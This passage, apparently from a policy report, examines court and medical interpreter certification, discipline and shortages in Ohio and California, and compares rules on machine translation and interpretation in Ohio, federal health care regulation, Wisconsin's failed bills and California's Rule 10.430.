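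The study wasn't an experiment, though. Interpreters who sought out more training may have been more careful or more fluent to begin with, and the hospitals that trained them may have differed in other ways. The comparison also involved only 20 visits.

Later studies also found that untrained interpreters do worse. Nápoles and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, coded transcripts of 32 primary care visits by Spanish-speaking patients. Untrained interpreters got 54% of the coded passages wrong, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video. Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk (2019) found that trained interpreters did better than untrained bilingual people in simulated police interviews.

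All four studies compared people by training or professional status, so none shows that passing a court examination reduces errors in court. A direct test would record hearings and compare certified and uncertified interpreters in the same language. It would be harder to run than a clinic study, partly because courts seldom keep a record of what was said in the original language. The case for court examinations is therefore based on their content, since someone who can't interpret a recorded cross-examination in a quiet room is unlikely to manage a live one. This is a good reason to keep very weak candidates out of court, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a pass mark of 70 and one of 65.

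### When a certified interpreter performs badly

Certified interpreters must also follow a code of conduct. Codes typically require them to interpret accurately and completely, remain impartial, keep information confidential, and tell the court if something prevents them from doing the job properly. Under the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Rule 83* (2024), grounds for revoking a credential include substantially breaking the code and lying on the application.

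A code can be enforced only if someone notices that an interpreter has broken it. Other interpreters are well placed to notice, but they may not want the task. Ohio proposed barring interpreters from recommending colleagues they knew to be unqualified. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators opposed the change in its *Comments on the Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence* (2025), arguing that checking credentials is the courts' job. The association is right about credentials, which a judge can look up without help, but only someone who knows both languages can hear that a certified interpreter is getting the testimony wrong.

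California adopted statewide procedures for reviewing credentials in 2018, almost four decades after its first examinations. A revised draft, published with the Court Interpreters Advisory Panel's *Minutes of Open Meeting with Closed Session* (2025), lays out the process:

1. Anyone may file a complaint, signed under penalty of perjury. An individual has 90 days from the alleged misconduct.
2. Staff of the Judicial Council's interpreter program assess the complaint within 30 days and may then investigate.
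3. If they find grounds for a sanction, they file charges, which the interpreter can contest before an administrative law judge.
4. Three members of the advisory panel, one of them a court interpreter, review the judge's proposed decision. The sanctions run from a reprimand to permanent revocation.

Interpreters can be sanctioned for "gross incompetence", but staff acknowledged that existing procedures gave them no structured way to evaluate it. The state tested interpreters carefully before certifying them, but had trouble judging whether complaints about their accuracy were justified.

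The panel voted unanimously in October 2025 to add a skills assessment, which would be available only in Spanish at first. The interpreter would work through recorded scenarios by video, and at least two trained evaluators would score the performance. The assessment would have no pass mark and is mainly meant to identify what the interpreter should improve. An interpreter who still performed poorly after more training could have to retake the certification examination, and could lose the credential after failing to pass within 12 months. The draft would also let staff issue disciplinary letters without a hearing and post each letter's subject and terms on the interpreter's public listing. The panel planned to seek public comment on the draft, which has an effective date of January 1, 2027.

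These are sensible additions, but the 90-day limit will exclude many of the people an interpreter has harmed. Someone who speaks no English may learn of an error only when a bilingual relative or a new lawyer looks at the case. The mistakes in the Texas plea came to light on appeal. Courts have 30 days to report a problem from when they learn of it, but defendants get no extra time if they learn of it late. Interpreters can also end a disciplinary case by surrendering their credentials, which at least removes them from the courts' list but leaves the complaint undecided.

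It is hard to establish how often interpreters lose their credentials. Staff gave no number of complaints, sanctions or revocations when they presented the revised procedures to the panel in May 2026, and investigations stay confidential unless they end in a sanction. If revocations are rare, an outsider can't tell whether that is because interpreters are good or because complaints seldom lead to discipline. The Judicial Council could answer this without naming anyone by publishing the number of complaints each year, by language and outcome.

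### The argument over lowering the bar

Economists often object to occupational licensing because people already in a trade benefit from keeping others out. Interpreters also stand to gain. Nancy Festinger's daily rate more than tripled after she passed the federal examination. NAJIT, which represents more than 1,000 interpreters and others in the field, opposed Ohio's plans for lower tiers and asked for a new "master" tier with the highest pay.

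In most licensed trades, though, practitioners dominate the boards that control entry. Courts set the interpreters' examinations and also pay for their services. A shortage costs the courts money and delays their cases, so they have a reason to make entry easier. NAJIT's letter doesn't fit the theory neatly either, since NAJIT also used it to ask Ohio to make training cheaper, drop a duplicate language test and recognize sign language certifications from other states.

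In Ohio, the court that needs more interpreters can also change the pass mark. Under its old rules, a candidate who scored at least 60% in every part of the oral examination but missed the 70% mark became "provisionally qualified" for up to 36 months. In 2025 the court proposed making this status permanent. It also proposed a "conditionally approved" tier for people scoring at least 55%, for limited uses that Court News Ohio said included ancillary services such as information counters and probation programs.

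NAJIT replied that the new tier was redundant and that provisional interpreters should still have to pass within 36 months or lose their status. It also objected to letting some interpreters skip an available oral examination if Ohio had fewer than ten certified interpreters in their language.

Ohio's amended rules for court interpreters took effect in November 2025. They made provisional status permanent and "adjusted" the passing scores, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules* (2025). The size of the adjustment is unclear. WYSO's *Amid shortages, Ohio Supreme Court amends requirements for court interpreters* (2025) reported that the minimum score for provisional status had fallen from 65% to 55%, but the old minimum was 60%, and the court's website still listed 60% in July 2026.

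Bruno Romero, who manages the court's language services, told WYSO that the change gives courts a pool of people to use "in a pinch", when they might otherwise hire somebody from an agency or off the street without knowing that person's ability. This is a strong argument where the alternative really is someone untested. A person who conveyed 55% of the scoring units missed nearly half of the hardest material, which is alarming, but the court at least knows that person's score.

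Making provisional status permanent is harder to defend. The old deadline gave provisional interpreters a reason to improve, but now they can stay below the certification standard for their entire careers. California similarly lets provisional interpreters keep working after repeatedly failing the exam. The new Ohio rules do require courts to give certified interpreters priority and document their efforts to find qualified ones. NAJIT also wanted closer monitoring to stop courts from using provisional interpreters to save money.

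California's 2026 proposal would let candidates for interpreter certification keep a passing score on any section of the exam for two years and retake only the sections they had failed. The passing mark would stay at 70 points, and candidates would still have to pass both parts of sight translation together. Arizona, Minnesota, Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island already allow candidates to carry scores over. The change would also apply to scores since 2023, which would make 61 people immediately eligible for certification if they agreed to work for the courts for three years. That would be a large increase, since only 102 people passed in a single sitting from 2023 to 2025.

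One panel member worried that letting candidates carry over passing scores would lower the standard of competence. The staff report maintained that it wouldn't, because every section keeps its pass mark. The member has a point. Suppose a borderline candidate has an even chance of passing each of the three parts at each sitting, independently of the others. Over four sittings, which is two years of spring and fall tests, the candidate has about a 41% chance of passing all three parts in the same sitting at least once. If passing scores carry over, the chance doubles to about 82%, even though the candidate hasn't improved.

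Still, the change may be worth making, because the one-sitting rule also rejects competent interpreters who do badly on the day. In spring 2026, 17 candidates came within one to three points of passing every section. Such candidates may already be working in court as provisional interpreters, in which case certifying them would change their title more than the quality of interpretation.

The panel sent the proposal to the Judicial Council's October 2026 meeting without asking for public comment because it considered the changes operational. Of the 61 people who would qualify immediately, 52 interpret in Spanish, the language in which the skills assessment will first be available. California could check the result at modest cost by giving the assessment to those 52 and to interpreters who passed in one sitting, and seeing whether the evaluators can tell the groups apart.

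## What happens when no certified interpreter is available

California law requires a certified interpreter in Punjabi, but uncertified people do most of the Punjabi interpreting in the state's courts. California has three certified Punjabi interpreters, according to the Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025). In the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, they handled 28% of the Punjabi "events", the unit in which courts log interpreting, and provisional interpreters handled the rest.

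### Where California is short

For Spanish, by contrast, courts logged 635,060 events that year and had 1,354 interpreters to call on, or about 469 events each, roughly two per working day. These figures are weak evidence for or against an urgent need for interpreters, though the Judicial Council of California presents them as a sign of one. Its *2025 Language Need and Interpreter Use Study* (2025) counts one person's business on one day's docket as a single interpretation, so a two-minute postponement counts the same as a full day of trial. Some of the 1,354 interpreters also spend part of their time on depositions and other private work.

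The share of events that went to a certified or registered interpreter is a better measure. The interpreter counts below are from 2024 and 2025, and the shares are from fiscal year 2023–24.

| Language | Interpreters | Events with a certified or registered interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,354 | 98.6% |
| Cantonese | 25 | 83.8% |
| American Sign Language | 50 | 82.1% |
| Farsi | 11 | 62.7% |
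| Tagalog | 6 | 54.9% |
| Portuguese | 8 | 51.1% |
| Arabic | 10 | 37.9% |
| Mixteco | 3 | 31.3% |
| Punjabi | 3 | 28.1% |

The council also estimated how many more interpreters the state needs in the ten languages with the greatest shortages. Its numbers match a simple calculation. If three Punjabi interpreters cover 28.1% of events, covering all of them would take 3 ÷ 0.281, or about eleven, so the state needs eight more. The estimate for all ten languages is 75 more interpreters. This assumes that each new interpreter would do as much court work as the current ones and could get to the courts that need them.

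Although the state has more than 1,800 credentialed interpreters, seventy-five is nearly twice the number of people who passed the oral examination in 2025, which was 39 in all languages together. Most candidates are Spanish speakers, and letting candidates carry over passing scores would also help mainly in Spanish. The reform is meant for repeat candidates who have already passed two or more sections. From 2022 to 2024 there were 152 of them, 111 taking the exam in Spanish and 41 in other languages, according to the Judicial Council of California. The reform can't help in Mixteco, which has no certification exam.

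### Why the courts can't simply hire more

About a third of California's credentialed interpreters are 65 or older. The Judicial Council of California's age count included roughly 1,800 interpreters, only 54 of them under 35. The courts employed 799 interpreters in fiscal year 2021–22 and 673 in 2024–25, while the number of contractors rose from 1,035 to 1,193. In July 2024 nearly a third of the employee positions were vacant.

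Interpreters employed by the courts average about $95,700 a year plus benefits. A certified contractor would have to work 273 full days to match that salary at the state's standard rate of $350 a day, but many negotiate more, sometimes above the federal rate of $566, at which 169 days would be enough. Contractors can also go home when their case ends, while employees often have to stay until five. Courts' spending on contractors rose 42% in one year, according to the Judicial Council of California, and in 2023–24 the interpreter program overspent its appropriation by about $4.6 million.

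State law makes the shortage worse by limiting courts to 100 days a year with the same certified contractor. In a language with three interpreters, a court could reach the cap and have to appoint someone uncertified while a certified interpreter was free to work. Court managers, staff and labor representatives complained about the cap, and the council recommended that the legislature repeal it or limit it to Spanish.

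Other large court systems have similar trouble. New York's state courts lost 66 staff interpreters in New York City between 2019 and 2025, a 27% drop, according to amNY. A New York freelancer earns $385 for a full day and a staff interpreter earns $70,000 a year, so a freelancer can match the staff salary in 182 days, not counting benefits. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that fewer than 30 full-time interpreters cover all of Cook County, which includes Chicago. That count leaves out part-time and freelance interpreters, so we can't tell from it how many hearings go uncovered. Low pay, stressful conditions and the psychological toll of the work make interpreters hard to recruit and keep.

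### The fallbacks

A court that can't find a certified interpreter can postpone the hearing, bring one in remotely, appoint a provisional interpreter, rely on a relative, or go ahead without an interpreter. Workforce statistics show little about what these options are like for the person who needs the interpreter. *Language Access in California Courts* (CRLA, 2026), a letter that California Rural Legal Assistance and other groups sent to a Judicial Council committee on August 4, 2026, describes some of those experiences. *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns* (Chang, 2026) reports that 35 legal and community groups backed the letter's demands.

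The letter's account of these incidents comes from the advocates, who chose examples that supported their case and did not name the judges. A published reply from the courts is hard to find. The letter is decent evidence that such incidents happen, but not a good basis for estimating how often.

Postponing a hearing does not reduce accuracy, provided a certified interpreter comes next time, and the court file shows the new date, but the delay burdens the person waiting. In a Los Angeles eviction case, according to CRLA, two judicial officers pressed a Cantonese-speaking tenant to go ahead without an interpreter. One warned the tenant's lawyer that waiting would hurt her client in settlement talks because the landlord's legal fees were mounting. The lawyer refused to proceed without an interpreter. A tenant without a lawyer might well have agreed to, and the file could then have looked as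 though she had chosen freely.

Remote interpreting can shorten the wait. A New York court that needed a Tamil interpreter found the only one available in Sri Lanka, amNY reported. California courts used video for 11% of interpretations in 2020–21 but only 3% in 2023–24, with another 1% by telephone. Los Angeles and its neighbors used video for 6.5%, while the region that includes San Diego and Orange counties used it for 0.2%. Tulare County recorded 22,936 interpretations that year, none by video or phone. The Judicial Council of California considers video underused and wants a statewide directory of interpreters trained for it.

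Nápoles and colleagues found that professional interpreters in clinics made about as many errors on video as in person, which is encouraging. Remote interpretation is harder in a courtroom because several people speak and the defendant needs simultaneous interpretation. CRLA and its allies report that people in the courtroom often have to use their own cell phones to hear the interpreter. Connections drop, and the person listening can't interrupt to tell the judge. Some judges, impatient with consecutive interpretation, order simultaneous interpretation over equipment that can't handle it. If the line goes dead, the English record continues as normal, and a later reader would have no reason to think the defendant had stopped hearing the interpreter.

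The council cites a report in which about 90% of court users and 98% of court staff had a positive experience of remote civil hearings. Those figures cover remote hearings in general, so they don't resolve these complaints. The advocates say the council's annual reports on remote proceedings have not covered interpreting at all.

Courts need two interpreters for some languages, whether or not the interpreters work remotely. In relay interpreting, one person interprets from a language such as Mixteco into Spanish, and another from Spanish into English. This takes longer and gives each interpreter a chance to make a mistake, and an English transcript can't show which of them made it. But a court may have no better choice for an indigenous language whose few interpreters speak no English.

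Appointing a provisional interpreter lets the hearing go ahead, and it leaves the best record of any fallback that uses an uncertified person, because the judge must make findings and a form must be on file. Accuracy depends on the person, since some provisional interpreters have narrowly failed the certification exam and others have never taken it. California courts used 468 provisional interpreters in 2023–24, up 51% from 309 three years earlier, but total interpretations rose 62% over the same period as courts recovered from the pandemic. The growth in particular languages is more worrying. Provisional interpreters handled 4,197 Punjabi events in 2023–24, more than twice as many as in 2020–21, and their events in Mixteco de Guerrero, an indigenous Mexican language, rose from 10 to 856.

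Courts also have a financial reason to stop searching early for a certified interpreter. The state's standard daily rate is $220 for an uncertified contractor and $350 for a certified one. The limits on how many days provisional interpreters can work give courts a reason to keep looking, but a judge can extend those limits.

The Orange County Superior Court's small claims page tells litigants that they are responsible for finding an interpreter and can ask a friend or relative. According to CRLA, judges often let such people interpret without going through the provisional procedure, so the file contains no finding that they could do the job. The closest evidence on accuracy again comes from medicine. In the 2012 study of emergency departments by Flores and colleagues, untrained interpreters' errors were almost twice as likely as professionals' to be potentially harmful. A relative may also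 have a stake in the case or a reason to soften what someone says.

Courts sometimes ask a party's lawyer to interpret. In the Cantonese-speaking tenant's case, the court asked her attorney, who had to explain that although both women were ethnically Chinese, they had no language in common. Even a bilingual lawyer would struggle to interpret a hearing while listening for grounds to object.

Finally, a court may proceed without an interpreter. Another Los Angeles tenant, who spoke Spanish, came to a hearing that could have led to a lockout order. According to the advocates, the judicial officer ruled without waiting for the interpreter, calling the wait a waste of resources. The tenant learned what had happened only when the interpreter arrived after the hearing, though an English transcript of such a hearing would look complete. The letter describes the matter as routine in one place and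 as having significant consequences in another, and it doesn't give the outcome. Even if the hearing was minor, the tenant had less help than Negron, who got summaries during his trial.

Many people need an interpreter before they see a judge, but California's certification duty covers only court proceedings. The groups say self-help staff in Santa Barbara County tell Mixteco speakers to bring their own interpreters. In Yuba County, an office that helps people apply for restraining orders gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence English forms and told her to use Google Translate.

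### How much interpreting is uncertified

Uncertified people did roughly 5 or 6% of court interpreting in California, an estimate based on the Judicial Council of California's regional figures, weighted by number of interpretations. In 2023–24, they did 11.1% of the interpreting in the region that runs along the northern coast and includes San Francisco, and 7.0% in the inland region from the Central Valley to the Oregon border. The Los Angeles and southern regions used certified or registered interpreters for between 96.5% and 99.3% of the work throughout the four years of the study.

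Spanish makes up so much of the total that few people's chances are close to this average. A Spanish speaker in court has roughly a 1 in 70 chance of getting an uncertified interpreter, compared with about 7 in 10 for a Punjabi speaker. The northern coastal share nearly tripled in four years, although the council notes that some of the rise may come from reclassifying interpreters whose status courts had left unspecified.

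The estimate is also probably too low. Courts log interpretations, so the count leaves out hearings with no interpreter and probably those where a relative interpreted without being formally appointed by the judge. The statistics therefore cover provisional interpreters reasonably well but miss much of what the advocates complain about. Courts could fix this by logging every hearing at which someone needed an interpreter, even if none came.

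The studies of interpreting errors don't support such an estimate for hospitals. In the 2012 study, 65% of the visits had an untrained interpreter or none. Those visits took place in two emergency departments in one state, well before the current federal rule, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in American medicine today.

### The October 2026 dispute

Staff interpreters at San Francisco's superior court walked out for half a day on October 16, 2026, leaving some people without an interpreter that morning. Their union, the California Alliance of Legal Interpreters, had been negotiating since February, after its contract expired in December 2025. It wants higher pay and limits on remote interpreting in all twelve coastal Northern California counties it covers, according to *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’* (Solinsky Duryea,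 2026). Daniel Navarro, an interpreter in San Francisco, said the courts had been giving "lip service" to language access for decades.

Barmann (2026) wrote in *Court Interpreters Stage Walkout In SF, Other Counties* that the union wants pay parity with federal court interpreters, who reportedly earn at least 35% more. The gap may be larger. Staff interpreters in San Francisco's bargaining region earn between $85,946 and $104,478, according to the Judicial Council of California, while a federal post in San Diego was advertised in 2023 with pay starting at $131,889. The jobs aren't quite the same, since the federal one requires passing the federal exam, but an interpreter who can pass it has an obvious reason to leave the state courts.

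Courts in San Francisco's region also rely on uncertified interpreters more than courts in any other region, and in 2023–24 contractors did more of the region's interpreting than employees did. The union can therefore fairly argue that low pay undermines the certification rule. The union's position on remote work is harder to assess. Interpreters have good reasons to dislike bad audio, but staff also have a financial interest in preventing courts from hiring interpreters elsewhere to work by video. However, labor representatives interviewed for the workforce study wanted more remote work for employees and complained that contractors had more freedom to do it.

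The effect of a limit on video interpreting would depend heavily on the language. For Spanish, a limit could push courts to hire local staff, and a certified interpreter would probably still be in the room. For Punjabi, it may replace a certified interpreter on video with an uncertified one in person. A contract could avoid this by restricting video only where a certified interpreter is available to come to court.

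## Rules on when a machine may interpret or translate

Courts and hospitals that can't find an interpreter can now use software that interprets live speech (machine interpretation) or translates text (machine translation) without a human. Congress passed the Court Interpreters Act decades before either was good enough for a judge to consider using, and the Act has no provision on them. Lawmakers and courts that have since addressed when to allow them have reached quite different answers, and in some places nobody has decided.

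| Choice | Example | Live speech | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Ohio's courts | No AI in legal proceedings | No AI for legal documents, but courts may use it for signs and general information |
| Human review | Federal health care rule | Provider must offer a qualified interpreter | Provider may use software, but a qualified translator must review important or technical text |
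| Substitution | Wisconsin bills, which failed | Judge could use software instead of an interpreter | No separate rule |
| Silence | Public counters in California's courts | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Ohio's prohibition

Ohio's ban took effect on November 13, 2025, in Rule 87 of the Rules of Superintendence, the administrative rules for the state's courts. Rule 87 became Rule 9.09 on July 1, 2026, when the Supreme Court of Ohio reorganized all of these rules, according to the court's *Rules of Superintendence Restructuring* (2026) and *Superintendence Restructuring Reference Chart*.

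Ohio courts can't use AI to interpret speech in "any substantive legal proceeding, case, or court function", whether as audio or captions, Heisig reported in *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (2025). They also can't use it to translate legal forms, court orders, probation conditions or any other text that may affect the outcome of a case or someone's rights. They can use it for signs, opening hours, web pages and chatbots, provided they tell the public that they used AI and that the result may contain errors.

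The court's commentary warns that AI interpretation can be wrong, misrepresent what someone said and breach privacy. Both the litigant and the judge may get wrong information. The commentary also relies on an Ohio statute that requires courts to appoint a "qualified" interpreter and to administer an oath before the interpreter starts work, and on appointment rules that list only human interpreters.

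The argument about errors would weaken if software became as accurate as a certified interpreter, and the Supreme Court of Ohio noted in its proposal that the rule might change as technology advances. Better software wouldn't solve the problem of the oath, because an interpreter who swears to be accurate and then isn't can lose her credential, and there is no comparable penalty for a program. Ohio's legislature could drop the oath for software, but it would then have to decide who is responsible for the program's errors.

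Ohio adopted the ban during a shortage of interpreters. Demand for court interpretation had tripled since 2014 while the roster shrank, WYSO reported. The state had 275 interpreters in October 2025, according to Heisig, and only one for some dialects. The same amendments made it easier for people with lower examination scores to keep working, so the court preferred interpreters who had scored below the certification standard to software it hadn't tested.

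That preference is reasonable where such people exist, but where they don't, an Ohio judge can appoint a "language-skilled" interpreter, who only has to satisfy the judge. Under the Supreme Court of Ohio's proposed appointment rules, the judge would try this untested person in the courtroom before using a certified interpreter on video. NAJIT wanted to abolish the language-skilled category because remote interpreting makes qualified people available in almost every case. NAJIT has the better argument, and a court that bans software because of its errors should also worry about errors by untested people.

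The exception for signs and general information can be hard to apply. Ohio's examples of safe material include office locations. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), guidance for the National Center for State Courts, accepts software for directing someone to the restroom but urges caution about where to file papers or find a particular courtroom. A wrong answer to either question could lead someone to lose their case. Chatbots are riskier than signs because a court can check a sign before putting it up, while a chatbot writes its answer when someone asks. Users may also move from general information, such as opening hours, to questions about their own case, such as whether they have to attend a hearing.

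Ohio asks courts to review these translations only "when possible" and lets any proficient native speaker do it. NAJIT wanted mandatory review by certified translators or interpreters. An incident that Spulak describes suggests a middle position. Staff from the National Center watched one court's pilot tool repeatedly translate "court" as a sports court. Visitors were confused, and employees didn't understand why because they couldn't read the language. Any native speaker would have caught that mistake, so Ohio's low bar for reviewers is probably fine for signs, but the review itself should be mandatory.

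The ban on machine translation of legal documents may go too far. Read literally, it stops a court from having software draft a translated form for a professional to correct, a practice Spulak suggests to save effort. A court that has to pay professionals to translate every form from scratch will probably offer its forms in fewer languages.

### Human review in health care

The federal health care rule deals with machine translation in one sentence, section 92.201(c)(3), which applies whenever a hospital, clinic or other covered provider uses the technology. The sentence was unchanged in the eCFR as of July 20, 2026. Elsewhere, the regulations define machine translation as automated, text-based translation without a qualified human translator, sometimes with an option for audio input or output.

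Review is mandatory if any one of these conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access. A consent form would qualify.
- Accuracy is essential, as it is for the dose of a drug.
- The source is complex, non-literal or technical.

The lawyer Nguyen (2026) points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that many health care documents will meet at least one of the conditions. The Dari-speaking patient's discharge instructions meet all three. A map of the parking lot probably meets none, so the hospital can give her an unchecked machine translation.

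When one of the conditions holds, a "qualified human translator" must review the translation. Translators, like interpreters, must meet a standard of skill and ethics but don't have to pass an exam. The sentence requiring review doesn't specify when it must take place, whether the reviewer must fix errors, or whether the hospital must keep a record. Someone who skims a page and signs off on it has arguably reviewed it. The hospital also decides which of its documents meet the conditions.

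According to Nguyen, the HHS Office for Civil Rights told providers in a December 2024 letter that if a translator cannot check a machine-translated document during an emergency, the check must follow as soon as practicable afterward. The office also advised providers to warn patients that such a document may contain errors. When it wrote the rule earlier that year, the office had declined to require human review of every machine translation or to make providers tell patients when they had used one.

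The office's decision not to require review of every translation makes sense, because a parking map doesn't need the same scrutiny as a consent form. Its decision not to require notice is harder to understand. A printed warning costs almost nothing, and Ohio requires one even on a translated web page. Without a warning, a patient has no particular reason to doubt a leaflet or ask for an interpreter.

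For speech, a separate clause, section 92.201(c)(1), requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is needed, and doesn't let the provider use software and check the output later. Nguyen describes the review requirement as covering interpretation too, but the regulation refers to the "underlying text" and "source documents", which suggests that the requirement covers only written translation.

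The distinction between translating and interpreting has a practical basis. A translator can correct a machine-translated discharge sheet before the nurse hands it over, but when software speaks the wrong dose aloud, the patient has already heard it. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to hear each sentence in both languages before the patient did, and a person who can do that could interpret instead.

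A harder case is a nurse with a translation app on a tablet. The app can count as machine translation even if it talks, because the definition allows for audio. The hospital must still offer an interpreter for the conversation. Suppose the patient declines, as she may, and the nurse uses the app to explain five heart drugs. Accuracy is essential, so a translator should review the output, but nobody can do so in time. The rule lists people a hospital may not rely on, including children and untrained staff, but doesn't mention software. A hospital's lawyer might argue that the app is therefore allowed. The general requirement that language services be accurate would still apply, and the safest course is to use a telephone interpreter.

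### Whether the health care rule changed in 2026

Some of the same regulations' provisions on sex discrimination are no longer in force, as Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) reports, but the duties to offer an interpreter and to review machine translations remain. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity in October 2025, and the health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce the extension, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026).

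A final rule the health department issued in 2026 may matter more. It ends the use of disparate impact, meaning unintentional discrimination, as a test under Title VI (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Justice Department had already done this in its own regulations.

The department has just narrowed its view of discrimination, but this should weaken Section 92.201 less than a general ban on discrimination, because the section spells out what a provider must do. An investigator doesn't need to compare outcomes between groups to check whether a qualified translator reviewed a discharge sheet. Medicare, Medicaid and the children's health insurance program also have some of their own language assistance rules, according to the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025). But all of these rules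 depend on investigators checking, and the department may check less often as a result of its narrower view.

### Wisconsin's attempt at substitution

The Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 292* (2025) would have let a judge use "artificial intelligence or other machine assisted translation" in any civil or criminal proceeding, "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter". Municipal courts and state agencies holding hearings could have done the same.

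Wisconsin law has a procedure for people who want to waive an interpreter. Under AB 292, using software would not have required a waiver, so a judge could have replaced the interpreter without the person's consent. The bill set no accuracy test for the software and didn't require the judge to look for a human interpreter first, make findings or record the original speech. A California judge has to put more on the record to appoint a provisional interpreter than a Wisconsin judge would have had to under the bill to replace an interpreter with software.

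Using software "in addition to" a human interpreter is a better idea. The software might flag a possible omission for somebody to check, such as the knife in the San Francisco assault case. But this would add to a court's costs, which the sponsors wanted to reduce.

AB 292 never got a floor vote. A second bill, AB 377, combined the use of AI in place of interpreters with a declaration that English was the state's official language. LegiScan's *WI AB377* shows that the Assembly passed it 51 to 45 on January 15, 2026. A Senate committee recommended it 3 to 2 on March 11, but the full Senate never voted, and the bill failed when the session's business ended on March 23.

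Its sponsors cited the cost and shortage of interpreters. At a hearing in March, Senator André Jacque said that "rapidly improving AI" could spare local governments "burdensome expenses", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026). The shortage is real, and the sponsors' argument is strongest when the alternative is no interpreter or months in jail waiting for one. The Los Angeles tenant whose hearing went ahead before the interpreter arrived might well have been better off with a translation app.

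AB 292 would have let a judge use software for a Spanish speaker even when a certified interpreter was free in the same courthouse. Courts would also save money most easily on Spanish, because they need interpreters for it most often. But the shortage of interpreters is worst in less common languages, where, as Spulak notes, translation software has tended to perform worse because it has less text to learn from.

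Opponents of the bill included the State Bar of Wisconsin, Disability Rights Wisconsin and the state's American Civil Liberties Union. Amanda Merkwae of the ACLU said that mistakes could lead to someone being jailed or a parent losing custody, and that the bill put victims' rights at risk as well as defendants'. She cited examples in which AI had translated "trial" as "test" and "due date" as the date of a birth. These examples show that errors happen, but not how often. A fair comparison also needs the error rate of the person who would otherwise interpret.

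The critics' point about appeals holds whatever the error rate, because a state law allowing software can't remove a defendant's federal constitutional rights. A defendant convicted after a machine-interpreted trial could argue that he hadn't been able to follow it. One retrial would use up the savings from many hearings. Jenny Buechner of the Wisconsin Association of the Deaf raised a separate objection, telling lawmakers that American Sign Language uses movement and facial expression that written or spoken language doesn't capture.

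Republicans answered some of the objections by barring AI interpretation where someone was accused of a "violent" crime. This would have protected a defendant like Negron, who stood trial for murder, but the type of charge is a poor guide to how much depends on the language. The rule would not have protected someone facing years in prison for selling drugs, a parent about to lose custody, or a tenant about to lose her home. Ohio's test of whether an error could affect the outcome or a person's rights better reflects the actual risk.

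Jessie Rodriguez, the only Republican to vote against the bill in the Assembly, acknowledged the shortage but doubted that AI could handle the terms and idioms of many languages. A more modest proposal, to let human interpreters work in trials by video or telephone if the parties agreed, also died that session without reaching a vote in the Assembly.

### Court counters and California's Rule 10.430

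People with limited English often need help outside the courtroom, from a clerk or a self-help center, where California's certification duty doesn't apply. The Yuba County office that reportedly sent a Dari speaker to Google Translate was therefore not breaking it. Health care has no equivalent gap because the federal rule covers a provider's whole health program, including the billing desk.

Ohio closes part of the gap indirectly. The Supreme Court of Ohio's proposal defines a "case or court function" as a hearing, trial, conference or other appearance before a judge or court official. It classes information counters, self-help centers, mediation programs and probation functions as "ancillary court services", so the ban on AI interpretation doesn't clearly cover them. A separate rule lists who may provide language help in ancillary services. Everyone on the list is a person, from certified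 interpreters to court employees who have shown that they speak the language, and it doesn't include a clerk using a phone to interpret. Explicitly applying the ban to information counters would have been clearer.

California's general rule on generative AI, Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, took effect in September 2025. It requires any court that lets its staff or judges use generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must cover anything staff use the technology for, including work at the clerk's window. Many other court systems also have general AI policies, and the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Artificial Intelligence Resource Library* lists examples from Delaware, Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania.

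Whether Rule 10.430 reaches a translation app depends first on whether the app counts as generative AI. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT plainly does. An older dedicated translation program is more doubtful, even though a clerk would use both in the same way. If the app does count, the required policy has three terms that matter at a counter:

- Staff may not enter confidential or personal information into a public system. This would rule out typing a survivor's account of abuse into a free app.
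- Staff must take reasonable steps to verify that the output is accurate. A clerk who speaks only English can't do this for Dari.
- The court must disclose when a written, visual or audio work that it gives the public consists entirely of generative AI output.

A strict reading of the rule would keep monolingual clerks from using these tools for almost anything important. In practice, a court could adopt a policy that complies on paper and leave clerks at a busy window to decide what counts as reasonable. The rule regulates the software but doesn't specify when a human interpreter is needed or require the court to offer one, so it can't serve as a language access rule.

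Spulak's guidance is closer to what staff at a court counter need. It advises courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom or for explaining legal procedure. Under the guidance, staff may use it to give directions, arrange a referral or find out roughly what somebody needs, but they should be trained to recognize when a simple question becomes a legal one. Courts should also get informed consent using a professionally translated explanation, keep a record of the tool's input and output, and provide a way to complain.

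The record is the most useful of these safeguards, because someone who misses a deadline over a phone's mistranslation will have trouble proving it if the exchange disappeared when the clerk closed the app. Consent offers limited protection, since a person who needs a restraining order today may accept any help on offer. The same guidance from SAFE-AI, a task force on AI in interpreting, also recommends letting people switch to a human interpreter at any time, which would help here.

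All of this was advice, and in 2025 few courts had much experience to base it on. Of eleven states that answered a National Center survey, only one used machine translation in any form, for English captions.

### Federal guidance and immigration courts

Until 2025, the Justice Department discouraged courts and other recipients of federal money from relying on software alone for translation. Its 2011 guidance, cited by Spulak, strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added" and recommended having a qualified professional check the result. In 2021, an interagency committee repeated the advice for vital information.

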